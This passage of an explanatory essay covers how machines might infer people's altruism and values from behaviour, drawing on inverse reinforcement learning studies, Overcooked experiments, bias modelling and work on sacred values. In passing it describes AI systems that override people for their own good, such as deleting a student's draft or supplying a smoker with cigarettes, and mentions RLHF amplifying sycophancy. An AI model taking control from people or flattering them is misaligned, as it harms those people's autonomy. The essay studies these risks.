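| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

With the stability gap, using four groups cut the error in the altruism weights to about a fifteenth and the error in the intrinsic rewards to about a seventh. The competing methods' poor scores are less informative, because Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted those methods to the altruism formula but did not extend them to several groups. The direct method did surprisingly well with a single group, which the theory suggests should leave a lot undetermined. Its assumptions may have made up for the missing evidence, since the simulated agents matched them exactly. The method was less reliable in four-player games, where it got worse as the number of recorded games grew.

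The methods also depend on what the observer assumes beforehand. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the initial probabilities over rewards almost uniform, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. The methods worked poorly on agents who acted almost at random or almost perfectly, much as an observer learns little about Ana if she never slips.

### Kind partners from unkind chefs

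If a machine estimated people's altruism separately from their intrinsic reward, it could serve what they want for themselves without copying their spite. This is close to what Russell's rule of ignoring malice requires. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried this approach in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, where three chefs work in pairs. One wants to deliver soup, another wants to cook it, and the third wants both. All three are selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, and they can get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the pot.

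After inferring the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recorded games, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism weight to values from −8 to 8. They measured error as the difference between how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with an ideal partner that knew the true rewards. The error was 0.025 when the machine had watched all three pairs and 0.330 when it had watched only one. It was 0.450 with MAMQL and 0.548 for a partner that imitated the chef it replaced. So a machine can learn how to be kind by watching chefs who never were, as long as it infers what they wanted for themselves.

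Worryingly, when the researchers using MAMQL raised the AI partner's altruism weight, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse. The partner maximises its own inferred reward plus the chosen weight times the chef's inferred reward, so mistakes about what the chef wants matter more as the weight rises. For example, if a chef blocks the pot out of spite and the machine infers that he likes standing there, a higher weight will make it give more priority to helping him stay there.

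### One weight for everyone

All the chefs and players in these tests were simulations built on the formula that the researchers then fitted. The results show that the methods can recover altruism weights when such weights exist, but they do not show whether people have them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, applied a related method to recordings of real animals foraging together and found different rewards for leaders and followers. They aimed only to find rewards compatible with the animals' behaviour and do not claim to have recovered the true ones.

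Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent cares equally about everyone it meets. Their theorem relies on this, because it uses the same $\lambda$ in both groups. Many people would do much more for a friend than for a colleague they dislike. Changing such a person's partner also changes her $\lambda$, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

They also assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which they consider reasonable among people who know each other well. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that people see what happens to others but not how rewarding those others find it. They train agents that judge another's situation by what they themselves would have gained in it. If Ana judges this way and would love a coffee herself, she may bring one to a colleague who hates coffee. An observer who assumes that she knows his tastes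 will conclude either that he likes coffee or that she wants to annoy him.

A less obvious assumption is that everyone has the same beta. Without money as a common scale, an observer judges how strongly people want things partly from how reliably they choose them. Suppose Alice and Bob want things equally strongly, but Bob's beta is twice Alice's. An observer that assumes equal betas will infer that Bob's wants are twice as strong as they are. Half of Alice's true $\lambda$ is then enough to explain how much she does for him, so she seems half as kind as she is.

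Even a correctly measured $\lambda$ combines several motives. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), which describes a way to generate traffic scenarios, makes this criticism of models that place drivers on a single scale from selfish to altruistic. Such a scale can give the same score to a selfish driver, who cares only about his own safety, and a reckless one, who cares about nobody's. People who dislike inequality don't fit a single weight either, because they want others to have more when they themselves are ahead and less when they themselves are behind. A single $\lambda$ also can't separate Alice's concern for Bob from her envy of him, however many partners the observer sees her with.

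### Learning altruism from 300 people

Researchers at the University of Washington have tried to get an AI to learn altruism from people. The first version of their study, posted in 2023 as *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, proposed that an AI should acquire the moral codes of the community it works in. For the journal version, *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more because earlier research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist.

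The participants also played a version of *Overcooked*. Each had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible, at ten points a soup. In the kitchen next door, another chef had to walk much further for onions and called for help whenever it passed the counter between the kitchens empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion on that counter, but this took time and so lowered their score. They did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

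In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants shared 0.14, a difference of one onion for every ten soups. The difference was statistically significant, but it was less than half the standard deviation within either group, so ethnicity is a weak predictor of how much a particular person will share. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78 percent of the White participants and 52 percent of the Latino ones. Oliveira and colleagues mention gender and political leaning as other influences that deserve study.

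The researchers then cut the first-round games into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the shared counter. In 476 of them, about one in six, the player gave the onion away. For each group of players, they trained a neural network to score states of the game from features such as whether the player was holding an onion. The method starts with a guess at the scores, trains an agent to maximise them, compares the states the agent visits with those people visited, and adjusts the scores to reduce the difference. With the value of onions in the player's own pot set at 1, the value of the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

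The 0.27 figure should not be read as a measure of how much these players cared about the other chef. According to Oliveira and colleagues, a trace ends when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. So if the other chef holds an onion during a trace, it cannot be the one the player is giving in that trace. Having an onion on the shared counter also scored higher for the Latino group, but this could reflect enjoyment of giving as easily as concern for the recipient. The other chef's repeated calls for help may also have mattered, since some people give because they hate to disappoint someone who expects a gift.

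Oliveira and colleagues tested the learned scores on six new kitchen layouts without retraining. In each layout, they divided the average score along a path that led to sharing an onion by the average score along a path that led to cooking with it. The ratio was higher for the Latino-trained agent in all six, so the difference between the agents carries over to new kitchens, but nobody checked how people would behave in them.

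In a more ambitious test, the agents decided at each step whether to keep their money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers linked the two games by hand, treating the other chef's onion as "other agent has the resource" and onions in one's own pot as "I have the resource". The Latino-trained agent again donated more often. But "having the resource" meant only having more than nothing, and agents were penalised for running out. For an agent with ten units, the only downside of giving one away was therefore a higher chance of running out later. The altruism weight determined how much of that risk it would accept. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether Latino and White people differ in the same way in this game.

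The human players also gave up very little by helping. They received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so anyone who did not care about the score could help without making a sacrifice. The players' generosity also changed quickly, and a weight learned from the first round would not reflect that change. In the second round they swapped kitchens, and half of them met a computer-controlled chef who helped them. Back in their original kitchen, those players shared significantly more than before, while players who had received no help shared about as much as they had at first.

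In a statement from the University of Washington (2025), the study's senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. This could help with customs that nearly everyone in a place observes. It seems poorly suited to altruism, because people within each group differed from one another much more than the groups did. It would be better to learn how generous a particular user is than to guess from their ethnicity.

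### Giving the same at any price

The kitchen experiments represent concern for others as a weight on someone's reward or a score for some feature of the game, and duty fits neither very well. Suppose Ana thinks she ought to share a windfall with a stranger, however much the stranger gains. She gives nine times in ten, whether the stranger gets twelve dollars or four. Putting these rates into the equations gives a $\lambda$ of zero and a beta of about −0.55, which would mean that Ana doesn't care about strangers and tends to choose whichever option she likes less.

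A designer who noticed the negative beta could add a constant $d$ for the act of giving, so that giving is better than keeping by $12\lambda - 4 + d$ at one price and $4\lambda - 4 + d$ at the other. Because Ana gives equally often at both prices, $\lambda$ must then be zero and $\beta(d - 4) = 2.2$, which is again one equation with two unknowns. To find $\beta$ and $d$ separately, the observer would have to change what giving costs Ana, for example by asking her for eight dollars. Even then, $d$ would be the same whether she gives from duty or for the pleasure of giving.

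The constant may also apply only in some settings. Oliveira and colleagues cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk's finding that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The payoffs are the same, but the players may infer from the description which obligations apply. A machine trained only on the plain version of the game would have no feature for the tradition.

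An observer could learn more about Ana's motive by offering to have someone else pay the stranger. If she gives because she enjoys it, she will probably refuse, whereas if she gives only because she thinks the stranger should get a share, she may be glad to keep her money.

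## Can it tell a sacrifice from a mistake?

Ana's answer to that offer would help to explain why she gives, but only if she is reasonably good at choosing what she wants. An observer who does not know how good she is at this cannot work out from her behaviour what she wants, however long the record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed this by modelling a person as two parts. A reward function $R$ describes what she wants. A planner $p$, which includes all her skill, habits and biases, turns a reward function into behaviour. Her behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$.

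The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work back to $p$ and $R$. This is like trying to tell which two numbers somebody multiplied to get 12. They might be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. Similarly, any reward function at all could lie behind Ana's record, given the right planner. All of these pairs fit nine gifts in ten:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What a machine should do for her |
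|---|---|---|
| Her own dollars plus 0.70 of the stranger's | Usually takes what she prefers ($\beta = 0.5$) | Help her give |
| Only her own dollars | Usually takes what she likes less ($\beta = -0.55$) | Stop her giving |
| As little money as possible for both of them | Usually takes what she likes less ($\beta = -0.5$) | Make them both poorer |
| To do exactly what she did in each round | Always takes what she prefers | Repeat her choices |
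| Nothing | Gives nine times in ten by rote | Anything |

The Ana who wants everyone to be poor is the altruist with both her goal and her way of choosing reversed. The two reversals cancel out, just as −3 × −4 equals 3 × 4. This works for every pair of goal and way of choosing. If a person maximises $R$, someone who wants $-R$ and always picks the worst option by that measure will do the same things.

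Watching Ana in more situations does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in all of them. A second price helped to measure her altruism weight only because the observer assumed that she follows the Boltzmann formula. Without some such assumption, a machine can't even rule out a large shortfall by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible.

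### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would reject all but the altruist as far-fetched. Scientists often deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, so one might hope that this preference would pick out the altruist. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Their argument has four steps:

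1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function and get Ana's behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given her behaviour, a few extra lines are enough to produce the Ana who wants nothing and acts by rote, or the Ana who wants to do exactly what she did.
3. These silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
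4. A sensible pair also has to state how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. Her behaviour does not contain this information, so a sensible pair is probably longer.

The last step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people has to include the size of each bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

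The shortest program for Ana's behaviour might itself work out what she wants and then how she would pursue it, since her brain may do something similar. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the silly ones, but length would still be a poor basis for deciding whether to help her give or to stop her. Reversing both signs in the sensible pair adds only a few symbols. Which version is shorter could depend on the programming language, and observing Ana for longer would not widen the gap.

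Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. They compare this to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree when they judge what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Evidence from inside a person's head could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only with four tens. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he has the four tens, and call so that he wins a lot of money. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether she called because she expected to win or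 to lose. But nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain so that an observer could do this.

### Correcting the generous and serving the addicted

Suppose a machine assumes that people want only money for themselves. Ana's choices earn her an average of \$6.40 a round, so the machine can raise this to \$10 by keeping the money for her every time. It would count this as a gain of \$3.60 a round, even though the strangers would lose an average of \$10.80. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. If the robot has mistaken a sacrifice for irrationality, it will take control away from someone who made the sacrifice deliberately.

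A machine that assumes people are rational makes the opposite mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict very well when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value. If the model treats each cigarette as something the smoker wanted on balance, a machine that serves those wants will supply more cigarettes.

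Neither mistake is easy to fix, because a machine that classes more choices against self-interest as errors will correctly identify more addictions but also mislabel more sacrifices. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano notes the lack of guidance on how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part. He suggests that researchers working on inferring people's goals should pay particular attention to how they model human mistakes.

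### Modelling temptation

One approach is to build known biases into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using hyperbolic discounting. In this model, a person divides the value of anything that will happen after a delay $d$ by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures her impatience. The value she gives a reward therefore rises steeply just before it arrives, which can make her abandon her plans.

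This can explain weakness of will in Ana's case. Suppose giving brings her an immediate pleasure worth 6, while keeping the money for the rent brings a benefit worth 10 a day later. Let $k$ be 1 per day. A week ahead, giving is worth $6/8 = 0.75$ and keeping is worth $10/9 \approx 1.11$, so she resolves to keep the money. When the moment comes, giving is worth 6 and keeping is worth $10/2 = 5$, so she gives. An observer who ignores discounting will conclude that she values giving more than the rent.

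Evans and colleagues tested their model on a simulated person looking for lunch. In three episodes, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to reach the café. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid walking past the doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same episodes, 54 percent also thought the person preferred the café. This is only weak evidence that people reason the same way, since the margin of error was seven points. In another experiment, the explanations that 120 people rated highest were giving in to temptation and avoiding it.

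A bias that the observer knows about can even make a person easier to understand. In an example from *Human irrationality*, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, while an overoptimistic person heads for the larger one, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

This approach's weak point with sacrifices is its assumption that people's real values are the ones they have at a distance from temptation. Suppose Ana resolves to stay out of other people's troubles, then comes across an injured man and spends the afternoon helping him. As in the doughnut example, she makes a plan and drops it when something comes close, so the model would count her kindness as giving in to temptation. She might say instead that she saw what mattered only when the man was in front of her, and the discounting formula gives no way to tell which of her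 two views to trust.

A machine that assumes the wrong bias can also reach absurd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated how long the work would take. A machine that accounts only for impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

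### Asking a language model to spot the bias

Horter and colleagues avoid writing a formula for each bias by lowering beta for judgements that a language model flags as biased. They tested their method on questions with a known right answer, using training data that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Their trained model answered 67.6 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4 percent for the original model and about 2 percent for models trained with a fixed beta.

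The result depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For biases it identified correctly more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than after training with a fixed beta. For four biases where the judge did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point.

There is no set of correct answers for judging sacrifices. One of the biases in the study was the sunk cost fallacy, which means carrying on with something because of what one has already put into it. Someone who keeps a promise after it has become hard to keep, or stays with a partner who has fallen ill, may appear to be committing this fallacy. A judge that mistook their loyalty for a fallacy would push beta towards zero, and the reward model would learn almost nothing from these choices. A negative beta would be worse, because the model would learn that they wanted the opposite.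 Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This defence is much stronger for errors about probability than for decisions about what to give up for someone else.

### Learning the biases from easier cases

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's biases without assuming what they were. They proposed starting with tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants, learning how that person turns wants into actions, and applying the result to other tasks.

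The same idea suggests a test for Ana. The observer could offer her a choice between \$10 and \$6 with no stranger involved. A money-lover with a beta of −0.55 would take the \$6 nine times in ten. If Ana takes the \$10, the observer can rule out that explanation, provided she wants money and chooses in the same way when a stranger is involved. Without the second condition, she could still be a money-lover who chooses well when only her own money is at stake but badly when a stranger is involved.

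Shah and colleagues make this kind of consistency an explicit assumption, and they call it a strong one, since people may have different biases in different tasks. They tested the approach on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around a grid, including impatient, short-sighted and overconfident ones. The scores show how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the reward function that each method inferred:

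| What the method assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks | 90% |
| The agent is close to rational | 86% |
| Neither of the last two | 3% |

The score of 3 percent is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because a method that learns wants and biases together, with nothing to constrain either, can fit the behaviour and still get the wants wrong. The learning methods also lost accuracy by using a neural network to imitate planning. For perfectly rational agents, they scored between 87 and 89 percent, while an exact model of planning scored 98 percent.

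Beliefs raise the same difficulty as biases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that more than one combination of reward, beliefs and impatience can fit the same behaviour unless the observer restricts them somehow. In some cases the observer can treat the reward as known, for instance by assuming that a player who is serving wants to win the game, and then infer her beliefs from her choices. Nobody can make an equally safe assumption about what Ana wants from a stranger, so her gift could reflect either generosity or the belief that the twelve dollars are coming to her.

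Her behaviour after the first payment would help tell a sacrifice from a mistake. If she misread the instructions, she will probably stop giving once she sees who got the money. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a similar case with two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows the buttons are random has no reason to prefer either one. But if someone who is still learning gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples.

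The observer has to realise that the person is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan watched a learner make 181 attempts. An observer who assumed that the learner had known the grid from the start gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4 percent expected from guessing. Even an observer who knows that someone is learning may not find out much. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, an observer who can assume only that the learner will do about as well as possible in the long run can infer her favourite action in each situation, but nothing general about how she ranks the others.

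### Doing the best one can with limited thought

Resource-rational models treat people as doing the best they can with limited time and attention. On this view, many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts, so the observer needs fewer special assumptions about error. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an algorithm that plans only a few steps ahead and allows for other people doing the same. It can therefore recognise that someone wants to open a fridge even if they have forgotten they need their hands free.

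This approach could explain some of Ana's choices. She may have forgotten that the rent was due, or she may share out of habit because comparing the options every time is not worth the effort. But the observer still needs to know what the habit is for. A selfish Ana might share because she usually deals with people who will meet her again and can return the favour. Her gifts to strangers would be side effects of a rule that benefits her elsewhere. A kind Ana might follow the same rule because it is an easy way to be decent. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers can derive human goals from what our shortcuts were originally good for, because this assumes that our goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

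### How accurate does the model have to be?

All these repairs replace a crude model of choice with a better one, which will still be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how much this matters. A wrong value for beta turns out to be harmless in their setting, because it only multiplies the whole inferred reward function by a constant and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. (This does not cover a mistake about beta's sign, which would turn the ranking upside down.)

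Mistakes about how much people discount the future can be far more harmful. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are almost unrelated. They prove that if the observer assumes a discount rate that is even slightly wrong, the standard methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

This can happen with the chef who gets an advance on her reward when the soup is cooked and repays it with interest on delivery. The advance doesn't change her behaviour if the interest matches her discounting. But if the observer's interest rate is off by one percentage point, an advance of 1,000 leaves a discrepancy of 10, which would outweigh a reward of 1 for the soup. This is a worst case, since the proof allows advances of any size. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, provided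 the true one is still among them.

More recent work has found other ways a wrong model of choice can mislead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who compare two sequences of events and may choose one for what happens in it or for what they expect to happen afterwards. Someone who donates a kidney, for example, chooses to have an operation. If the record ends with the operation and the learner counts only what is in the record, it will infer that she likes surgery.

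*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case where the learned reward has the wrong sign. Imagined raters compare four responses, divided into two groups of two. Their preferences are circular, so no set of scores can fit them exactly. The raters favour one group on a weighted average of the log odds, but the best-fitting scores give that group the lower average. The example is artificial, but it shows that a reward model can fit the data as closely as its form allows and still get the direction of a preference wrong.

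### Testing people by making things fail

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study people who learn from experience but misperceive it. Suppose a volunteer chooses each week between two hospitals. Her visits go well 80 percent of the time at one and 40 percent at the other, but she notices only half of her successes. She will behave exactly like a volunteer who notices every success and whose visits go well 40 and 20 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that if two such people start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart. In the paper's simulations, classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

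Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad news more heavily the surer she is. The observer makes one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person stops choosing it, while a strongly biased one hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types reliably. The researchers consider even this far too disruptive for real people, and they call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes.

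The test also assumes that people choose an option for its results. Someone who visits a dying friend every week may keep going however badly the visits turn out, because she promised to or because she thinks friends should. Her choices would look the same as those of someone who can't take in bad news. Biechy and colleagues recognise that the apparent bias may reflect a correct belief, and that systems need an independent way to check.

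### People who give a great deal

People who give up a great deal for others seem to care about them unusually strongly, which suggests that such gifts are not usually mistakes. Nautilus' *People Really Want to Be Good* reports on a study by Kyle Law, Seoyeon Bae and others, which used anonymous surveys from almost a million people in more than 100 countries. Most respondents put the well-being of others ahead of status or personal gain. People who had donated organs to strangers scored much higher than average on altruistic motives, as did members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most efficient ways to help.

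The researchers used this difference to check whether people were just trying to look good. If they were, ordinary respondents should have scored about as high as the organ donors, but they didn't. This means that not everyone simply gave the most flattering answer, though the answers could still be somewhat flattering. Donors may also describe themselves as caring partly because they have donated. Even so, the scores are hard to explain if donors are money-lovers who keep choosing wrongly. They are weaker evidence about any one donor, who may have felt pressured by a relative or misunderstood the risks.

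Careful thought is evidence that a choice was not a mistake, but a lack of it is weaker evidence that the choice was one. A kidney donor has to go through medical tests and can withdraw at any point before the operation, so the donation is unlikely to be a momentary impulse. Someone who jumps into a river to save a child has no time to compare options, so the rescue is a non-optimised choice. It is not therefore an error, because a person can act at once on something she has cared about all her life.

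### Would she do it again?

Asking people whether they stand by what they did seems the most direct way to tell a sacrifice from a mistake. A smoker who wishes to quit and a donor who would donate again have both harmed their health, but only the donor stands by the choice.

A giver's statement that she stands by her gift is stronger evidence of a sacrifice if people rarely defend their mistakes. Suppose an observer thinks a gift is equally likely to have been a sacrifice or a mistake, and that 90 percent of people who make sacrifices stand by them. If 30 percent of people who make mistakes also defend them, a giver who stands by her gift is three times as likely to have made a sacrifice as a mistake. If 80 percent do, her answer is almost no evidence either way. The observer cannot get these percentages from the choices themselves, so they are normative assumptions too, though people can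 at least debate them openly.

Some mistaken givers are likely to defend what they did. As Nautilus notes, people often don't know why they acted and invent a reason without realising it. A kidney donor can't get her kidney back, so she has a motive to believe she was right. A rescuer who only slipped is unlikely to say so after his town has given him a medal. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. A woman brought up to put her brothers first may sincerely endorse every sacrifice she makes for them, because her upbringing shaped both her choices and her opinion of those choices.

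Regret is also ambiguous. If the recipient's body rejects a donated kidney, the donor may wish she had kept it and still think she was right to offer it. An interviewer should ask whether she would make the same choice again knowing only what she knew then. If she says yes, that is fairly good evidence that the gift expressed her values, but much weaker evidence that it was good for her, since she may stand by the choice because she thinks it was worth the loss.

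An assistant that suspects a mistake can often ask before the gift is made. It could remind Ana that the rent is due and that the twelve dollars will go to the stranger, then let her decide the next day. If she still gives, she has probably not misread the instructions or acted on a passing impulse. A delay would be the wrong test for someone standing on a riverbank, and it would favour Ana's cooler judgement over what she felt when she met the stranger. But it would leave the decision with her, and it would burden her much less than having a machine overrule her for her own good.

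## What happens when people will not trade one value for another?

To infer how much Ana cares about strangers, an observer has to assume that she would trade her own dollars for theirs at some fixed rate. Suppose a man offers her money for her best friend's address, and she knows he wants to harm the friend. She refuses a hundred dollars, then a thousand, then a million. A system that assumes an exchange rate can conclude only that her price is above a million dollars.

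She may have no price, because the two values may have no common scale on which she could trade one for the other. This is incommensurability, and it can take several forms:

- *Lexical priority*: Ana ranks her friend's safety above any amount of money, much as a dictionary puts every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B. Money matters to her only when the options are equally safe for her friend. Refusing the last offer costs her a million dollars.
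- *Constraint*: A journalist has promised never to name a source. She does not consider naming one, whatever the alternatives, and goes to prison for contempt of court.
- *Hard choice*: In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in occupied France can join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay with his mother, who needs him. Neither seems better to him, but they don't seem equal either. Whichever he chooses, he gives up something he cares about deeply.

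Someone who refuses money to break a rule may have either a lexical priority or a constraint. The two differ when breaking the rule would serve the same value elsewhere. A lexical ranking of friends' safety favours giving away one friend's address if that would save two equally close friends from the same danger. The journalist has a constraint, and so would not name one source even to stop a colleague from naming two.

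### Why one number is not enough

If nothing is uncertain, a single utility function can represent Ana's lexical priority. Let $L$ be 1 if her friend is safe and 0 if not, let $m$ be the dollars she receives, and let

$$U = L + \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

Every option that keeps her friend safe scores at least 1, and every betrayal scores less than 1, however much it pays.

The function fails when there is risk. One of the axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is continuity. Write $A \succ B$ for "she prefers $A$ to $B$". The axiom requires that

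$$A \succ B \succ C \;\Rightarrow\; pA + (1-p)C \succ B \quad \text{for some } p < 1,$$

where $pA + (1-p)C$ is a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Let $A$ be "friend safe and one dollar", $B$ "friend safe and no money" and $C$ "friend harmed and no money". Continuity then implies that Ana would accept some small risk to her friend for a dollar. If she truly puts her friend first, she would accept none. The function above gives $A$, $B$ and $C$ scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, so it implies that she would run any risk below one in three.

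Giving the harm more weight lowers the risk she will accept but does not eliminate it. If the harm weighs a million times as much as the dollar, she will still accept a risk of just under one in a million. Giving the harm a score of minus infinity does not help either, because every gamble with any risk of harm then scores minus infinity, so a 1 percent risk to her friend scores the same as a 99 percent risk.

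Constraints are also hard to apply to risk, since nearly everything people do carries some small chance of breaking a serious rule. Barrington (2022) proposes Filtered Maximization, a model that gives outcomes a "duty value", removes any act whose expected duty value is too low, and then picks the best of the rest by ordinary standards. Suppose that harming a friend has a duty value of −1 and the filter removes anything below −0.01. A good enough reason can then justify a half-percent risk of harming a friend, but nothing can justify a 2 percent risk. No expected utility function behaves like this, because a risk four times as large needs only about four times as much to outweigh it. One difficulty for the filter is that risks add up. Three acts that each carry a half-percent risk pass when judged separately, but fail when judged together as a plan with a risk of about 1.5 percent.

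The standard argument about hard choices tests whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Sartre's student has no preference between fighting and staying at home. If a utility function describes him, both options must have the same score, say 50. A slightly better version of fighting, perhaps with a better posting, would then score 51, and he should prefer it to staying at home. If he still has no preference, the original options were not equal, and no utility function can describe him.

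Sartre's student might find his choice hard only because he is unsure how much use he would be to the Free French or how his mother would manage. Wang (2025) replies in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict both exactly, though a minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because of ignorance.

Alternatively, the student may be unable to detect small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has a single utility function but can't tell options apart when their scores differ by less than some margin. With a margin of 2 points, this person would also pass the small-improvement test. But two successive improvements, each large enough to notice, would raise the score of fighting by more than 4 points,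 so staying at home could not be within 2 points of both the original and the final version. If the student still has no preference after two such improvements, an inability to detect small differences does not explain it.

### Offering money for sacred values

Psychologists call a value sacred, or protected, when people refuse to trade it for other things, especially money. In experiments reported in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues found that people responded with moral outrage to trades that put a price on such values. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2021) notes that some researchers measure sacredness with a single question about refusing material benefits. It also cites evidence that people who call a value non-negotiable are more inclined to endorse extreme acts for it, including giving up their lives.

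In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students to react to hypothetical peace deals. All of the participants opposed the compromises in these deals, and some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. This second group, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly four in five of the refugees.

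The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version required Israel to give up 99 percent of the West Bank. A second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

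The extra benefits made participants who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as economists would expect, but they had the opposite effect on absolutists. When the other side made a symbolic concession instead, the odds that an absolutist Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell by three quarters. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence is unlikely to explain these changes.

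The absolutists found a compromise over land or a right worse when it came with money. Lexical priority does not predict this. If Ana ranks her friend's safety first and money second, she should refuse to betray her friend with or without payment, but she should find the betrayal slightly less bad if she is paid. A function describing the absolutists' values would need a separate term for accepting money for land or for a right, because the payment changed what the compromise meant to them.

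The deals were hypothetical, and outrage in a survey does not show what someone would finally accept. But the pattern also appears in an experiment about Iran's nuclear programme, described in Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. Participants who regarded the programme as sacred expressed less support for a deal, and more anger, when the version they read included a \$40 billion payment to Iran.

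In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 people to choose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, which ranged from preferring Coke or Pepsi to being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person. The participants could then offer to sell any answer for real money by naming a price between \$1 and \$100, or keep it out of the auction. If a roll of two ten-sided dice exceeded the price, they sold the answer and had to sign a document with the opposite statement.

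On average, people put 59 percent of their answers up for sale. They mostly asked for \$1 or refused to sell, and fewer people named prices closer to the \$100 limit. This suggests that raising the limit would not have bought many more answers. When participants who had been in a brain scanner repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, 96 percent of their answers about unsold values were the same.

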